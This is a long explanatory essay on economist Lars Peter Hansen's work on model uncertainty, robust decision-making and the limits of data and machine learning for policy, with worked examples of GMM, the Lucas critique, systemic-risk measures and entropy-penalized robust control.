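# Lars Peter Hansen on machine learning, uncertainty and robust economic decision-making

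## Hansen's career and his account of uncertainty

Lars Peter Hansen is an American economist at the University of Chicago who studies the links between financial markets and the wider economy. This work led him to study how investors, firms and governments should make decisions when the models they rely on may be wrong, and he has worked on that problem ever since. He shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Eugene Fama, a Chicago colleague, and Robert Shiller of Yale.

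Hansen took his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 1978, spent three years at Carnegie Mellon University and moved to Chicago in 1981, according to the career summary that accompanies Clement's *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (2015). He later became founding director of the university's Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center that began as the Milton Friedman Institute. His dissertation adviser at Minnesota was Christopher Sims, a specialist in economic time series who won the Nobel prize in 2011 together with the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent. Hansen was Sims's research assistant for "Macroeconomics and Reality", a lecture that challenged the econometrics of the day and proposed a way to measure economic shocks with few prior assumptions. After Sims died in March 2026, Hansen (2026), in *Hansen’s Reflection in Memoriam of Christopher A. Sims*, remembered him as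 "one of my most severe critics". (Sims's targets came to include the work on robust decisions that Hansen did with Sargent.)

The 2013 prize puzzled some observers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2013), honoured the three men "for their empirical analysis of asset prices", but Fama is the best-known defender of the view that markets price assets efficiently and Shiller is one of its best-known critics. Hansen contributed a tool for testing explanations. *The 2013 Nobel Prize to Fama, Hanson and Shiller* (2013), on the blog Conversable Economist, found no compact theme for the award and highlighted the prize committee's admission that economists do not fully understand how markets set asset prices.

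### The generalized method of moments

Hansen's technique, the generalized method of moments, lets economists test one economic relation without modeling the rest of the economy. For example, an economist might want to know whether stock prices make sense given how people save and spend. A full answer calls for a model of the whole economy, including financial markets, and a mistake in any part can spoil the result. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (2013), Hansen described his method as a way "to do something without having to do everything".

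The relation comes from a choice that every investor faces: spend a dollar now, or invest it and spend the proceeds next quarter. An investor who has already chosen well gains nothing by shifting one more dollar in either direction. The expected worth of the invested dollar must therefore equal the worth of the dollar spent:

E[m × R] = 1

Here R is the return (1.03 for a gain of 3%) and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The term m is what a dollar next quarter is worth to the investor today, and it varies with how next quarter turns out. Economists call it the stochastic discount factor. The standard formula around 1980 tied it to consumption:

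m = β × g^(−ρ)

In this formula, g is the growth of consumption (1.01 for 1%), β is a number just below one that measures patience, and ρ governs how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If β = 0.99 and ρ = 2, a dollar that arrives in a quarter when consumption grows by 1% is worth about 97 cents, and one that arrives when consumption shrinks by 2% is worth about $1.03. Stocks tend to do badly when money is worth most, so investors will hold them only if they pay more on average.

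If the theory is right, the pricing error, m × R − 1, averages zero. It must also be unpredictable. Were the error usually positive after a quarter of fast growth, investors could have noticed and bought more stock until the pattern disappeared. So the error must still average zero after the economist multiplies it by any quantity z that investors knew beforehand, such as last quarter's growth or last quarter's return:

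E[(m × R − 1) × z] = 0

The economist takes a long record of consumption and returns, tries values of β and ρ, and computes the average of this product for each asset and each z. Two assets and three choices of z (including the constant 1) give six averages. With only two unknowns to adjust, the economist can generally set only two combinations of the six to zero, and the remaining four are used to test the theory. Even if the theory is true, these four will differ slightly from zero in a finite sample. In his 1982 paper, Hansen worked out how large the differences would be by chance alone, so larger ones count against the theory. He also showed how to weight the averages to estimate β and ρ as precisely as possible.

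The procedure did not require a description of how firms produce or how the central bank behaves. It also did not require a list of everything investors knew, because an error that cannot be predicted from all the available information cannot be predicted from part of it either. Since the economist never specifies these things, mistakes about them cannot distort the test. However, a single relation will not forecast the economy or show what a new policy would do. Hansen presents the method as a first step in building a model in his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (2013).

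*Econometrica* rejected his first draft in 1979, but applications of the method won economists over. The most important was with Kenneth Singleton. Hansen told Clement that they had hoped to estimate quantities such as investors' aversion to risk, which they and others could then plug into bigger models. Instead, they found that the standard model did not fit.

Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan later showed how bad the misfit was without assuming any formula for m. In its simplest form, their result is that the standard deviation of m divided by its mean must be at least as large as the average extra return on a risky asset divided by the standard deviation of that return. If stocks beat safe bills by 6 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 16, the second ratio is about 0.38. If consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2%, the consumption formula can produce that much variation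 in m only when ρ is near 19. Few economists believe that people are so averse to risk. A person with ρ = 19 would give up more than 6% of their consumption to escape an even bet on gaining or losing 10%, while the same person with ρ = 2 would give up about 1%.

### Uncertainty outside and inside a model

One possible solution is a richer account of what investors dislike. John Campbell and John Cochrane proposed an influential one in 1999, in which aversion to risk rises sharply in bad times. Hansen became interested in another possibility, which concerns the expectation in the pricing relation, written E. This expectation is the one investors hold, but the economist has replaced it with an average over historical data. This is valid only if investors' probabilities match the true ones.

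This assumption is called rational expectations. John Muth introduced it in 1961, and Robert Lucas made it a standard part of macroeconomics a decade later. Before then, a modeler could give people whatever beliefs produced the desired result. The problem was worst in structural models, which describe how people and markets behave and which economists use to work out what would happen under a policy not yet tried. A policy could look successful in such a model simply because the people in it kept being fooled. Rational expectations ruled that out. The law of large numbers also supported the assumption, since people can learn the probabilities from a long enough history if those probabilities stay fixed.

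Hansen's lecture focused on an asymmetry that this assumption creates. The econometrician, who is outside the model, does not know its parameters, has to estimate them from limited data, and may doubt the model altogether. The consumers, entrepreneurs and policymakers inside the model also have to look ahead, but under rational expectations they already know the probabilities that the econometrician is struggling to find. Hansen suspected that real investors also struggle to find them.

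How hard this is depends on how quickly the data can settle the question. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 27,000 tosses. At one toss a quarter, that is nearly 7,000 years. The United States has quarterly national accounts from 1947 on, which give a little over 300 observations. That would be enough to detect a 60% coin but far too few for a 51% one. Small differences in long-run growth are similarly hard to detect, yet they compound into large differences in wealth. An investor can be rational and well informed and still be unsure about them.

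Such doubts would show up in prices and look like fear of risk. A contract that pays $1 in a recession and nothing otherwise might, leaving interest aside, sell for 20 cents. Investors might put the chance of a recession at 10% and value a dollar in a recession at twice its normal worth. Or they might put the chance at 20%, to be on the safe side, and value the dollar at its normal worth. Both give the same price. In his slides for the lecture, Hansen writes this as S = M × S̃, where S is the discount factor that an economist infers from prices, M is the departure of investors' beliefs from the economist's model, and S̃ is investors' attitude to risk. Rational expectations sets M to one everywhere, so S̃ has to account for all of S.

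If M could take any value, it could account for any outcome and would therefore explain nothing. Hansen complains that economists too often invoke "animal spirits" in this way. He proposes allowing only departures that are small in a statistical sense, so that someone with a long run of data would still have difficulty telling the investors' beliefs from the economist's model. He also suggests why investors are more fearful at some times than at others. They do not know how persistent changes in growth are. In a slump they guard against a model in which slumps last, and in a boom against one in which booms soon fade, so the compensation they demand changes with the state of the economy.

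This is not established, and Hansen does not claim that it is. He grants that doubt about models and extreme risk aversion can affect prices in much the same way, and that distinctions that are clear in the axioms of decision theory may not be visible in market data.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The lecture separates three things that ordinary talk of uncertainty runs together. The coin will serve for all of them.

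Someone who bets on a coin known to be fair faces *risk*. The outcome is unknown but its probabilities are not.

Now suppose the coin comes from a drawer that holds three kinds, which land heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and the bettor does not know how many of each there are. This is *ambiguity*, in which the decision-maker has several probability models and does not know how much weight each deserves. Hansen describes it as a two-stage lottery, where the first stage selects a model and the second draws an outcome using that model's probabilities. In *The Economic Analysis of Uncertainty & Uncertainty in Economic Analysis* (2017), he makes the same contrast with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 blue balls and the other with unknown contents.

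Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes both questioned in 1921 whether people can always put precise probabilities on the future. Daniel Ellsberg made the problem more concrete in 1961 with urns like Hansen's. Many people would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, whichever color wins. No single set of probabilities can explain this preference, because red and blue would both have to be less likely than one half in the unknown urn.

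A long-standing reply, developed by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, is to give each model a subjective weight, average across the models, and revise the weights as evidence comes in. This reduces the two stages to one, so the bettor can apply expected utility, the standard rule of choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted average of benefits. With equal weights on the three coins, the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. If it lands heads, the 70% coin becomes more credible and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to about 55%. The method is coherent and often convenient, but the answer depends on the starting weights. Hansen quotes de Finetti as conceding that any such opinion is "only vaguely acceptable" and that one should check what happens when it changes a little.

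*Misspecification* is the possibility that every model under consideration gives wrong probabilities, in ways nobody has written down. Suppose the coin repeats its previous result 80% of the time, a possibility the bettor never considered. Over a long run it still lands heads on half its tosses, so a bettor who knows only the three original models and updates their weights correctly will grow more certain, as the tosses accumulate, that this is the fair coin. That bettor will put the chance of five heads in a row at about 3%, when it is really about 20%. No choice of starting weights would have helped, because the right model was not among the three. A forecaster who made the same mistake about recessions would think long slumps much rarer than they are.

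Hansen does not fault a model simply for being wrong. In *Nobel Prize in Economics winner Lars Peter Hansen on imperfect models*, he told Marketplace that every model simplifies, and that one has to ask whether it is wrong in ways that matter for the question at hand. This is hard to do systematically because the errors are by definition unspecified. Hansen starts from a baseline model, the best available but not fully trusted, and examines a large family of alternatives that are statistically close to it. This makes misspecification much like ambiguity over a very large set of models, and the line between the two is less sharp in the mathematics than in the definitions. The approach also depends heavily on the baseline, and Hansen acknowledges that he has no recipe for choosing one beyond a preference for simple models with some basis in evidence.

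Hansen also suggests in the lecture that simpler policies may be more prudent when policymakers do not fully understand a complex problem. He explained this to Clement using Milton Friedman's case for simple monetary rules. Because monetary policy takes effect after long and variable delays, a central bank that fine-tunes its actions to one detailed model relies on the details it knows least about. A cruder rule might work tolerably well under several models. Hansen added that he had no formal proof of this and that some simple rules are bad.

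## Can data and machine learning settle policy questions?

Hansen dislikes the phrase "evidence-based policy". In "Purely Evidence-Based Policy Doesn't Exist", a February 2018 essay published by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, he argues that evidence seldom settles a policy question without a model to interpret it. Policymakers usually want to know what would happen under conditions that the data don't cover, such as a new kind of tax or bank regulation, and Hansen thinks that this takes a structural model. If evidence were enough, he reasons, economists who accept the same figures would not disagree so much about what to do.

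Hansen grants that data are plentiful and that machine learning can find patterns in them. But many important policy questions concern how an economy changes over time, where knowledge is sparse. A payments company can study billions of purchases a year, but a researcher studying severe American financial crises has few examples from the past hundred years besides the early 1930s and 2008.

Hansen's example is a dispute between two economic historians at Northwestern University. Robert Gordon expects slower progress from now on because he thinks the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique, with many inventions that could happen only once. Joel Mokyr expects progress to continue, partly because each new technology creates problems that call for more technology. Both know the same history but disagree about whether that century was unique, and one century is not enough evidence to settle the question.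 Their dispute concerns a forecast, so it illustrates only part of Hansen's case. Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder, because the policy may change the behavior that produced the data.

### Measurement without theory

Hansen traces the argument to the Cowles Commission, a research group then based at Chicago. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which dated the peaks and troughs of the American economy and averaged series such as pig-iron production and railroad bond yields over nine stages of the cycle. Tjalling Koopmans of the Cowles Commission attacked the book in a 1947 review called "Measurement without Theory". He argued that Burns and Mitchell had no principled way to decide what to measure, and that their averages could not show what would happen if the government tried to damp the cycle, because the attempt would change how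 firms and households behaved. Rutledge Vining replied in 1949 that existing theory was too limited to determine what to measure, and that economists would find better theories by exploring data with an open mind.

Jacob Marschak, also of the Cowles Commission, worked out when an analyst can do without a theory. Suppose a monopolist wants to know how much to produce after the tax on its product changes. If the tax has changed often and the new rate is within the range of past rates, the firm can look up which output earned the most profit at similar rates. If the tax has never changed, the firm has to know how its customers respond to prices and how its costs rise with output.

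In 1976 Robert Lucas showed that the danger is greater when people look ahead. Suppose that inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank has always aimed for 2% inflation, with random misses, and everyone expects 2%. The historical data will then fit a simpler formula perfectly:

unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

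A program that finds this pattern will predict that 6% inflation brings unemployment down to 3%. If the central bank acts on the prediction and keeps inflation at 6%, people will come to expect it, and unemployment will return to 5%. More data from before the policy change would only have narrowed the margin of error around the wrong prediction.

Suppose that in a second economy expectations play no part and the simpler formula is fully correct. Its history would look exactly like the first economy's, but the policy would work there. Thomas Sargent pointed out in 1976 that, in general, data from a single policy regime cannot distinguish such theories. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as surveys of what people expect or the experience of countries that changed regime.

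It is less clear how often the Lucas critique matters in practice. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature on it and found almost no good evidence that estimated relations had shifted in the way Lucas feared. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the usual tests would often miss such shifts in samples of realistic size. A reasonable guess is that past patterns are a fairly safe guide to the effects of small adjustments to a familiar policy, but not to those of a change of regime.

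Central banks have largely adopted Lucas's approach. The 2026 Nobel prize in economics went to Robert Hall and Michael Woodford for work in this tradition. According to Xinhua's *Why the 2026 Nobel Prize in Economics honors scholars tackling economic shocks* (2026), their models start from the decisions and expectations of households and firms and do not rely solely on statistical relations between inflation, output and consumption. Such models can still be badly wrong. Hansen observes in his essay that before 2008 the models in central banks' research departments typically gave the financial sector a passive role. He concludes that agreement on a model does not prove it is good, since many economists accepted these models and were then surprised by the size of the crisis.

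Hansen's position has hardly changed since the essay. In Luohan Academy's *Academy Dialogues* (2019), he said that the challenge was to build models suited to the new datasets. In *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, his slides for a workshop at Northwestern in August 2026, he notes that empirical researchers gravitate toward problems with rich data, but the data tend not to be rich in all the directions that matter for policy. He adds that models need "important subjective inputs" to fill the gaps. This is a significant concession because it means the economist's judgment affects the answer along with the evidence.

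### Systemic risk

Financial regulation is a good test of the argument because it has abundant data and few crises. After 2008, regulators wanted to measure systemic risk, roughly the danger that trouble in one part of the financial system will bring down the rest. A 2012 survey by Dimitrios Bisias, Andrew Lo and two colleagues listed 31 ways to measure it. Hansen called systemic risk a catch phrase in his interview with Clement, and he applied Koopmans's criticism to it in his essay "Challenges in Identifying and Measuring Systemic Risk". People use the term for a run on short-term funding, for losses that spread from bank to bank, and for the insolvency of a single very large firm, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

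One well-known measure of systemic risk, CoVaR, comes from Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier. Suppose the financial system has a 1% chance of losing more than 5% of its market value when bank A is having an ordinary week, and a 1% chance of losing more than 12% when bank A is in severe distress. Bank A's contribution is the difference, 7 percentage points. An analyst can estimate this from stock prices without knowing why the bank and the system move together.

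A regulator needs to know why. Perhaps other banks have lent to bank A and will lose their money if it fails, in which case shrinking bank A would make the system safer. Or perhaps bank A and the others all hold the same kind of mortgage, and house prices are falling. If bank A then has to shrink, it may sell its mortgages to the other banks and leave the system about as fragile as before. The measure could be 7 points in both cases. Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that it captures how losses occur together but does not isolate what causes them.

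Robert Engle and several coauthors developed another measure, SRISK, which estimates in dollars how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market, such as 40% over six months. For example, suppose a bank has debts of $900 billion and shares worth $100 billion, and its shares are expected to lose 60% of their value in such a crash. The bank would then have $40 billion of equity and $940 billion of assets. If a safe bank needs equity equal to 8% of its assets, this one would need about $75 billion and be short by about $35 billion.

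This estimate does not show what would happen if the regulator raised the capital requirement, even though it looks more like an instruction. If the requirement rises from 8% to 12%, banks may issue new shares or lend less, or lending may move to funds the regulator doesn't oversee. The estimate also depends on stock prices, which reflect what investors expect the government to do. If they expect a rescue, the bank's shares may fall less in a crash, and the bank will look safer than it would be without government help.

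The measures are still useful for deciding which firms to examine. Viral Acharya and colleagues found that a measure related to SRISK, calculated from prices in the year before the crisis began in mid-2007, helped to predict which financial firms' shares would fall furthest. But this ranking of firms under the rules of the time does not show how they would have behaved under different rules.

Hansen suspects that simpler policies may be more prudent. He illustrated this with monetary rules, but it is also relevant to bank regulation. A complicated rule may leave banks unsure what the regulator will do, in addition to their doubts about the economy.

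The best evidence for simple bank rules comes from Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England. The international rules on bank capital had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600 by 2012, mainly because they gave each kind of asset its own risk weight, often one calculated by the bank's own model. Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 large banks on the eve of the crisis. A crude ratio of equity to total assets was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived. But most of those banks did not face a binding limit on the crude ratio. Such a limit treats a government bond and a speculative loan alike, so a bank bound by it has a reason to swap bonds for loans. The Lucas critique therefore also counts against the simple rule. Many regulators now use both ratios.

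In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) also recommends simpler and more robust rules for central banks, but for a different reason. He argues that AI agents can learn how humans think and respond, while humans may be unable to anticipate what the agents will do. This puts a central bank that deals with such agents in financial markets at a strategic disadvantage. He also wants central banks to rely less on deliberate vagueness and some markets to be kept separate so that humans can fall back on them.

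### The case for machine learning

Hansen's critics can point out that many decisions require only a prediction. In 2015, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer illustrated this with two decisions about rain. Deciding whether to pay for a rain dance requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, while deciding whether to take an umbrella requires only a forecast. They argued that economists had neglected the umbrella problems, which are common in government. For example, inspectors must choose which restaurants to visit, and doctors must judge which patients will live long enough to benefit from an operation.

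Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues later studied bail in New York City, where judges decide whether a defendant may go home before trial. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. In their simulations, following its predictions could cut failures to appear by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without increasing failures to appear.

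Even this problem involved missing data, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. To deal with this, the researchers used differences between judges, who received broadly similar cases but released different shares of defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and compared the results. They could do this because lenient judges had released these defendants, so the outcomes were known. The method would not work for a release rate higher than any judge had tried.

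Economists have also adapted machine learning to questions about cause and effect. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published a widely used method in 2018, and one of their examples was whether access to an American workplace pension plan makes people save more. People with access tend to earn more, so directly comparing their savings with other people's would be misleading. The method uses machine learning to predict each person's savings from facts such as income, age and education, and to predict from the same facts whether the person has access to a plan. It then relates the errors of the first prediction to the errors of the second. If people with unexpected access also have unexpectedly high savings, researchers attribute the extra savings to the plan.

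This is an advance because the economist no longer has to guess the shape of the relation between income and savings. But the answer is right only if no unrecorded trait affects both access and savings. For example, thrifty people may seek out employers with good pension plans. The data on savings and access cannot rule this out, so the economist has to defend the assumption from knowledge of how people choose jobs, which in Hansen's terms is part of the model.

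The most serious challenge comes from the AI systems of 2026, which write down models, program them and reason about the results. Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, a White House economics staff of about 35, from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He thinks AI could do 95% of his work as a junior staff member there in the 1990s, which was mostly short analyses, forecasts and drafts. He has also built a system that writes an economics paper from a brief instruction in two to ten hours, and he considers the results decent. The work he would leave to people is mostly meetings, persuasion, testimony to Congress and briefing the president. He also treats whether AI could reproduce the council's past work as a separate question from what the council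 should do in future.

### Weak tools and missing data

Hansen's essay describes machine learning as a way to find patterns, which was a fair description in 2018. Some of the difficulties he discusses came from limited tools. One reason central banks' models gave finance a passive role is that models with an active financial sector were hard to build and solve. A research group might spend months on one such model. An AI system could build many and report which assumptions make the answers differ. It could also help with a problem Hansen raises from a study of Latin American monetary and fiscal history that he helped oversee. Neighboring countries followed very different policies, but without a common framework the result is a separate story for each of Colombia, Brazil and Argentina. An AI system can read all the histories and propose frameworks that fit them.

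In the inflation example, by contrast, the two economies have the same history, so no program given only that history can tell them apart, however intelligent it is. A capable AI system would notice the problem and look for other evidence, such as data from countries that raised their inflation targets. To use that evidence, it would have to decide whether people in those countries form expectations as Americans do, and it would then be building a structural model. Hansen's claim that policy needs a model therefore still holds, but an economist need not be the one to build it.

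AI could also suggest experiments that fill the gap. For example, a few courts can try a new bail rule, and the results will be informative. But trials have limits when a policy affects the whole economy. A training program may raise wages for a thousand workers in one city because few others have the skill, but raise them much less when ten million workers take it. Nobody can run a controlled trial of a new global banking system, because there is no second world economy to compare it with.

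Hansen also writes that economists use models to express trade-offs in social well-being as well as to understand events. Tighter bank rules, for example, may prevent a crisis in twenty years but reduce lending now. Even a perfect forecast of both effects would not determine how much present lending the added safety is worth.

### Hansen and Sargent on AI

Hansen has said little about AI. He mentions machine learning in only one sentence of the 2018 essay. In the August 2026 slides, he notes that his decision theory is similar to one branch of machine learning in some ways and different in others. He has also used neural networks to solve climate models. He does not discuss in the essay or the slides whether an AI system could supply the structural model.

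Sargent has said much more than Hansen on this question, but his views should not be attributed to Hansen. *诺贝尔经济学奖得主萨金特：AI发展尚处在“开普勒阶段* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, covers a speech he gave in Shanghai in September 2026. He rejected the idea that neural networks learn without a model. He said every AI algorithm contains a particular parametric model and many hidden assumptions about the world, and may fail when conditions move outside its training data. He compared today's AI to Johannes Kepler, who found the regularities in planetary motion without knowing their cause, and said nobody knows when it will reach the stage of Isaac Newton, who explained them. Koopmans had made the same comparison in 1947 to criticize Burns and Mitchell.

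In December, Sargent called AI "a very good co-author or graduate student" for narrowly specified tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Nobel Economist Sargent Says AI Cannot Replace Human Judgment*. He said it could not fill gaps in an economist's understanding and that he would not ask it to use a method he did not understand. This is hard to reconcile with Furman's experience of a system that produces a whole paper from a short prompt. Sargent's advice about checking the work is sound, but it does not show that AI will remain unable to fill those gaps.

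In a July lecture that NTU Singapore's *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026) summarizes, he made the more durable point that people or programs that learn from experience generally end up right about what they observe often but can stay wrong about what they rarely see. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. For instance, a regulator who believes that the failure of any large bank would cause a catastrophe will rescue every large bank. No large bank ever fails, so the regulator never finds out whether the belief was true. A much more intelligent regulator with the same records couldn't find out either.

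NTU Singapore also reports that Sargent sees a limit in his own kind of model. Rational-expectations models, too, make predictions about unprecedented policies that nobody could have learned from the data those models generate, and he regards relying on these predictions as an act of faith. A structural model makes it easier to see and dispute the assumption that replaces the missing evidence. The assumption may still be false, and the regulator has to decide what to do about the bank anyway.

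## Should decisions guard against wrong models?

A regulator has to choose a policy even when it cannot find out what the failure of a large bank would do. The standard rule, expected utility, is to choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from a few axioms about consistent choice, for cases where the probabilities are known. In 1954 Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are a person's own opinions.

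Savage's main argument is that choices should be consistent. His "sure-thing principle" holds that someone who would prefer policy A to policy B if a recession came, and would also prefer it if no recession came, should prefer A before finding out which will happen. People who depart from the rule can lose money for certain. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60% and values every bet at its worst case. She holds one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. She values each separately at 40 cents, so she will sell each for 41 cents. She then has 82 cents in place of a pair of tickets that was certain to pay $1. A trader with a single probability of rain would value the pair at $1, whatever that probability was.

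The decision rule also makes learning simple. A statistician can revise probabilities from data with Bayes' rule without knowing what decision the probabilities are for. In their chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent add that if the decision rule gives a single best choice, that choice is "admissible", meaning that no alternative does at least as well under every model and better under some.

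Expected utility also accounts for doubts about a model's parameters. Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), considers a policymaker who wants to close a gap but is unsure how strongly the policy works. If the effect averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a policymaker who wants to minimize the average squared miss should aim to close only 80% of the gap.

All of this requires a prior, which is a set of starting weights on the models. Savage knew that people often cannot state these weights precisely. In 1957 he wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision, but despaired of finding one.

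### A game against an imagined opponent

Control engineers faced a practical version of this problem. An autopilot tuned to one model of an aircraft can fail badly if the real aircraft differs slightly, so engineers looked for designs that work tolerably well for a range of models. Hansen and Sargent adapted these methods to economics, most fully in their 2008 book *Robustness*.

They describe the decision as a game. The decision-maker chooses a policy to maximize its average payoff. An imagined opponent then changes the probabilities to make that average as low as possible, but has to pay for every departure from the baseline model. The price is the penalty parameter, θ, times the relative entropy of the new probabilities, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ baseline probability), taken with the new probabilities. If u is the payoff and E the average under the baseline model, the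 policy's value after the opponent has moved is

robust value = −θ × log E[exp(−u/θ)]

and the opponent's best choice is to make

worst-case probability proportional to baseline probability × exp(−u/θ)

The second formula raises the probability of low-payoff outcomes, and more so when θ is small. When θ is very large, the penalty for distorting the probabilities is so large that the opponent barely changes them, and the rule approaches expected utility.

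For example, suppose a risky policy pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while a safe policy always pays 6. The risky policy's average payoff is 7, so it has the higher expected utility. At θ = 100, the opponent raises the chance of the bad outcome from 10% to 13%. The risky policy's robust value is about 6.56, still above the safe policy's 6. At θ = 20, the opponent raises the chance to 33%, which cuts the average payoff to 0.03. The relative entropy of this change is about 0.20, so the penalty is about 20 × 0.20 = 4. Adding this to the average payoff gives a robust value of about 4.03, so the safe policy is better. The two policies tie when θ is about 48.

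Now suppose the government can apply the risky policy to part of the country and the safe one to the rest, with payoffs in proportion. At θ = 20, the best robust choice is to apply the risky policy to about 22% of the country. The opponent then sets the chance of the bad outcome at 13.3%, which gives the two policies the same average payoff. Someone who believed the chance was 13.3% would therefore have no objection to the 22% plan. Hansen and Sargent show more generally that, under suitable conditions, a robust choice also maximizes expected utility for someone who believes the worst-case probabilities. A critic can then ask whether those probabilities are reasonable.

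They are still a tool for choosing rather than a belief, because they depend on what is at stake. In one of the chapter's examples, a decision-maker must identify which of two models produced some data. When both correct answers are equally valuable and there is no penalty for distortion, each model has a worst-case weight of 50%. If recognizing the second model is worth only half as much, that model's weight rises to 78%, even though the evidence is the same.

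### Doubting the models and doubting their weights

The 2008 approach, in its simplest form, has one baseline model and one penalty. Real policymakers usually have several models, and they may distrust both the models and the weights they have given them. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, call the models that have some scientific or economic motivation "structured" and allow every one of them to be wrong. A year later, Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, an article with the same title as the chapter, gave each kind of doubt its own penalty. Write πᵢ for the baseline weight on model i, θ₁ for the penalty on distorting each model, and θ₂ for the penalty on distorting the weights. With relative entropy as the measure of distance, the opponent minimizes

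average payoff + θ₁ × (average relative entropy of the distorted models) + θ₂ × (relative entropy of the distorted weights)

where both averages use the distorted weights. The solution has two steps. The first values the policy under each model separately, and the second combines the results:

Vᵢ = −θ₁ × log Eᵢ[exp(−u/θ₁)]

V = −θ₂ × log Σ πᵢ × exp(−Vᵢ/θ₂)

To see what the separation gains, compare the risky policy with a variant whose chance of failure is less certain. One model puts that chance at 2% and another at 18%, with equal weights, so the average is still 10%. A single penalty cannot distinguish the two policies: at θ₁ = θ₂ = 100, both are worth 6.56. Keeping θ₁ at 100 and lowering θ₂ leaves the value of the original policy unchanged, since there is only one model of it, but reduces the value of the variant:

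| θ₂ | Worst-case weight on the 18% model | Value of the variant | Better than the safe 6? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 51% | 6.56 | Yes |
| 20 | 57% | 6.42 | Yes |
| 5 | 75% | 5.90 | No |
| near 0 | 100% | 3.89 | No |

A government with θ₂ = 5 accepts the policy with the 10% risk and rejects the variant, just as people in Ellsberg's example prefer the urn with known contents.

The separation also matters for learning. Data can gradually show which model deserves more weight, but Hansen and Sargent assume that data cannot eliminate misspecification, because a model may go wrong in future in ways it did not before. They argue that a Bayesian could not solve this by adding more models and putting a prior on all of them, because no prior can cover every alternative. When the possibilities are infinitely varied, any prior puts all its weight on a set that is very small in a precise topological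 sense.

Some of the mathematical foundations came later. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule of this kind from axioms about two rankings. The first ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every structured model, even after an adjustment for that model's possible errors. This leaves many pairs unranked, but the decision-maker still has to choose. The second ranking fills the gaps cautiously, by choosing a certain outcome unless the first ranking favors the uncertain one. The resulting rule judges each policy by its lowest Vᵢ, as in the last row of the table. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms do not yet fully cover the less extreme rows. When every model is wrong, they interpret a model's weight as the probability that it is the best approximation of those available.

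### The same formula in machine learning

A branch of statistical learning theory called PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") uses almost the same mathematics. Here a learner has many possible prediction rules and a prior over them. Choosing the one that best fits the training data is dangerous when there are very many rules, since some will fit well by luck. The learner instead chooses a set of weights over the rules to minimize

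average loss on the training data + ξ × (relative entropy of the weights from the prior)

In the solution, each rule's weight is proportional to its prior weight × exp(−loss/ξ). If ξ is very large, the learner keeps the prior, and if it is close to zero, the learner puts all the weight on the rule that fits best. Hansen and Sargent point out that Bayes' rule is the special case in which ξ = 1 and the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

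The formulas imply that the weights move in opposite directions. Suppose two prediction rules have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, with equal prior weights and ξ = 0.1. The learner gives 88% of the weight to the first rule. Now suppose a policy would cause the same two losses under two economic models, with equal baseline weights and θ = 0.1. The worst case gives 88% of the weight to the second model, where the loss is 0.3. The learner shifts weight toward low losses to predict well, while the imagined opponent shifts it toward high losses to do harm. Hansen and Sargent distinguish the two problems by purpose, since the PAC-Bayes problem has no counterpart to the decision-maker who maximizes against this opponent.

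A government could combine the two methods by using the learner's weights as its baseline and then checking how its policy would perform if those weights were somewhat wrong.

### Sims's objections

Sims thought worst-case reasoning was a shortcut that might describe how people behave, but he did not think it improved on Savage's theory as advice. He saw no reason to recommend that policymakers violate the sure-thing principle, and he expected most of them to change their minds if someone showed them the consequences of doing so. He accepted shortcuts for a consumer buying a washing machine but thought a central bank should meet a stricter standard.

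This objection does not apply to the version with one baseline model and one penalty. The robust value ranks policies exactly as expected utility does for someone who trusts the baseline completely but measures payoffs by −exp(−u/θ). That person obeys the sure-thing principle and is simply more averse to risk. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge this equivalence.

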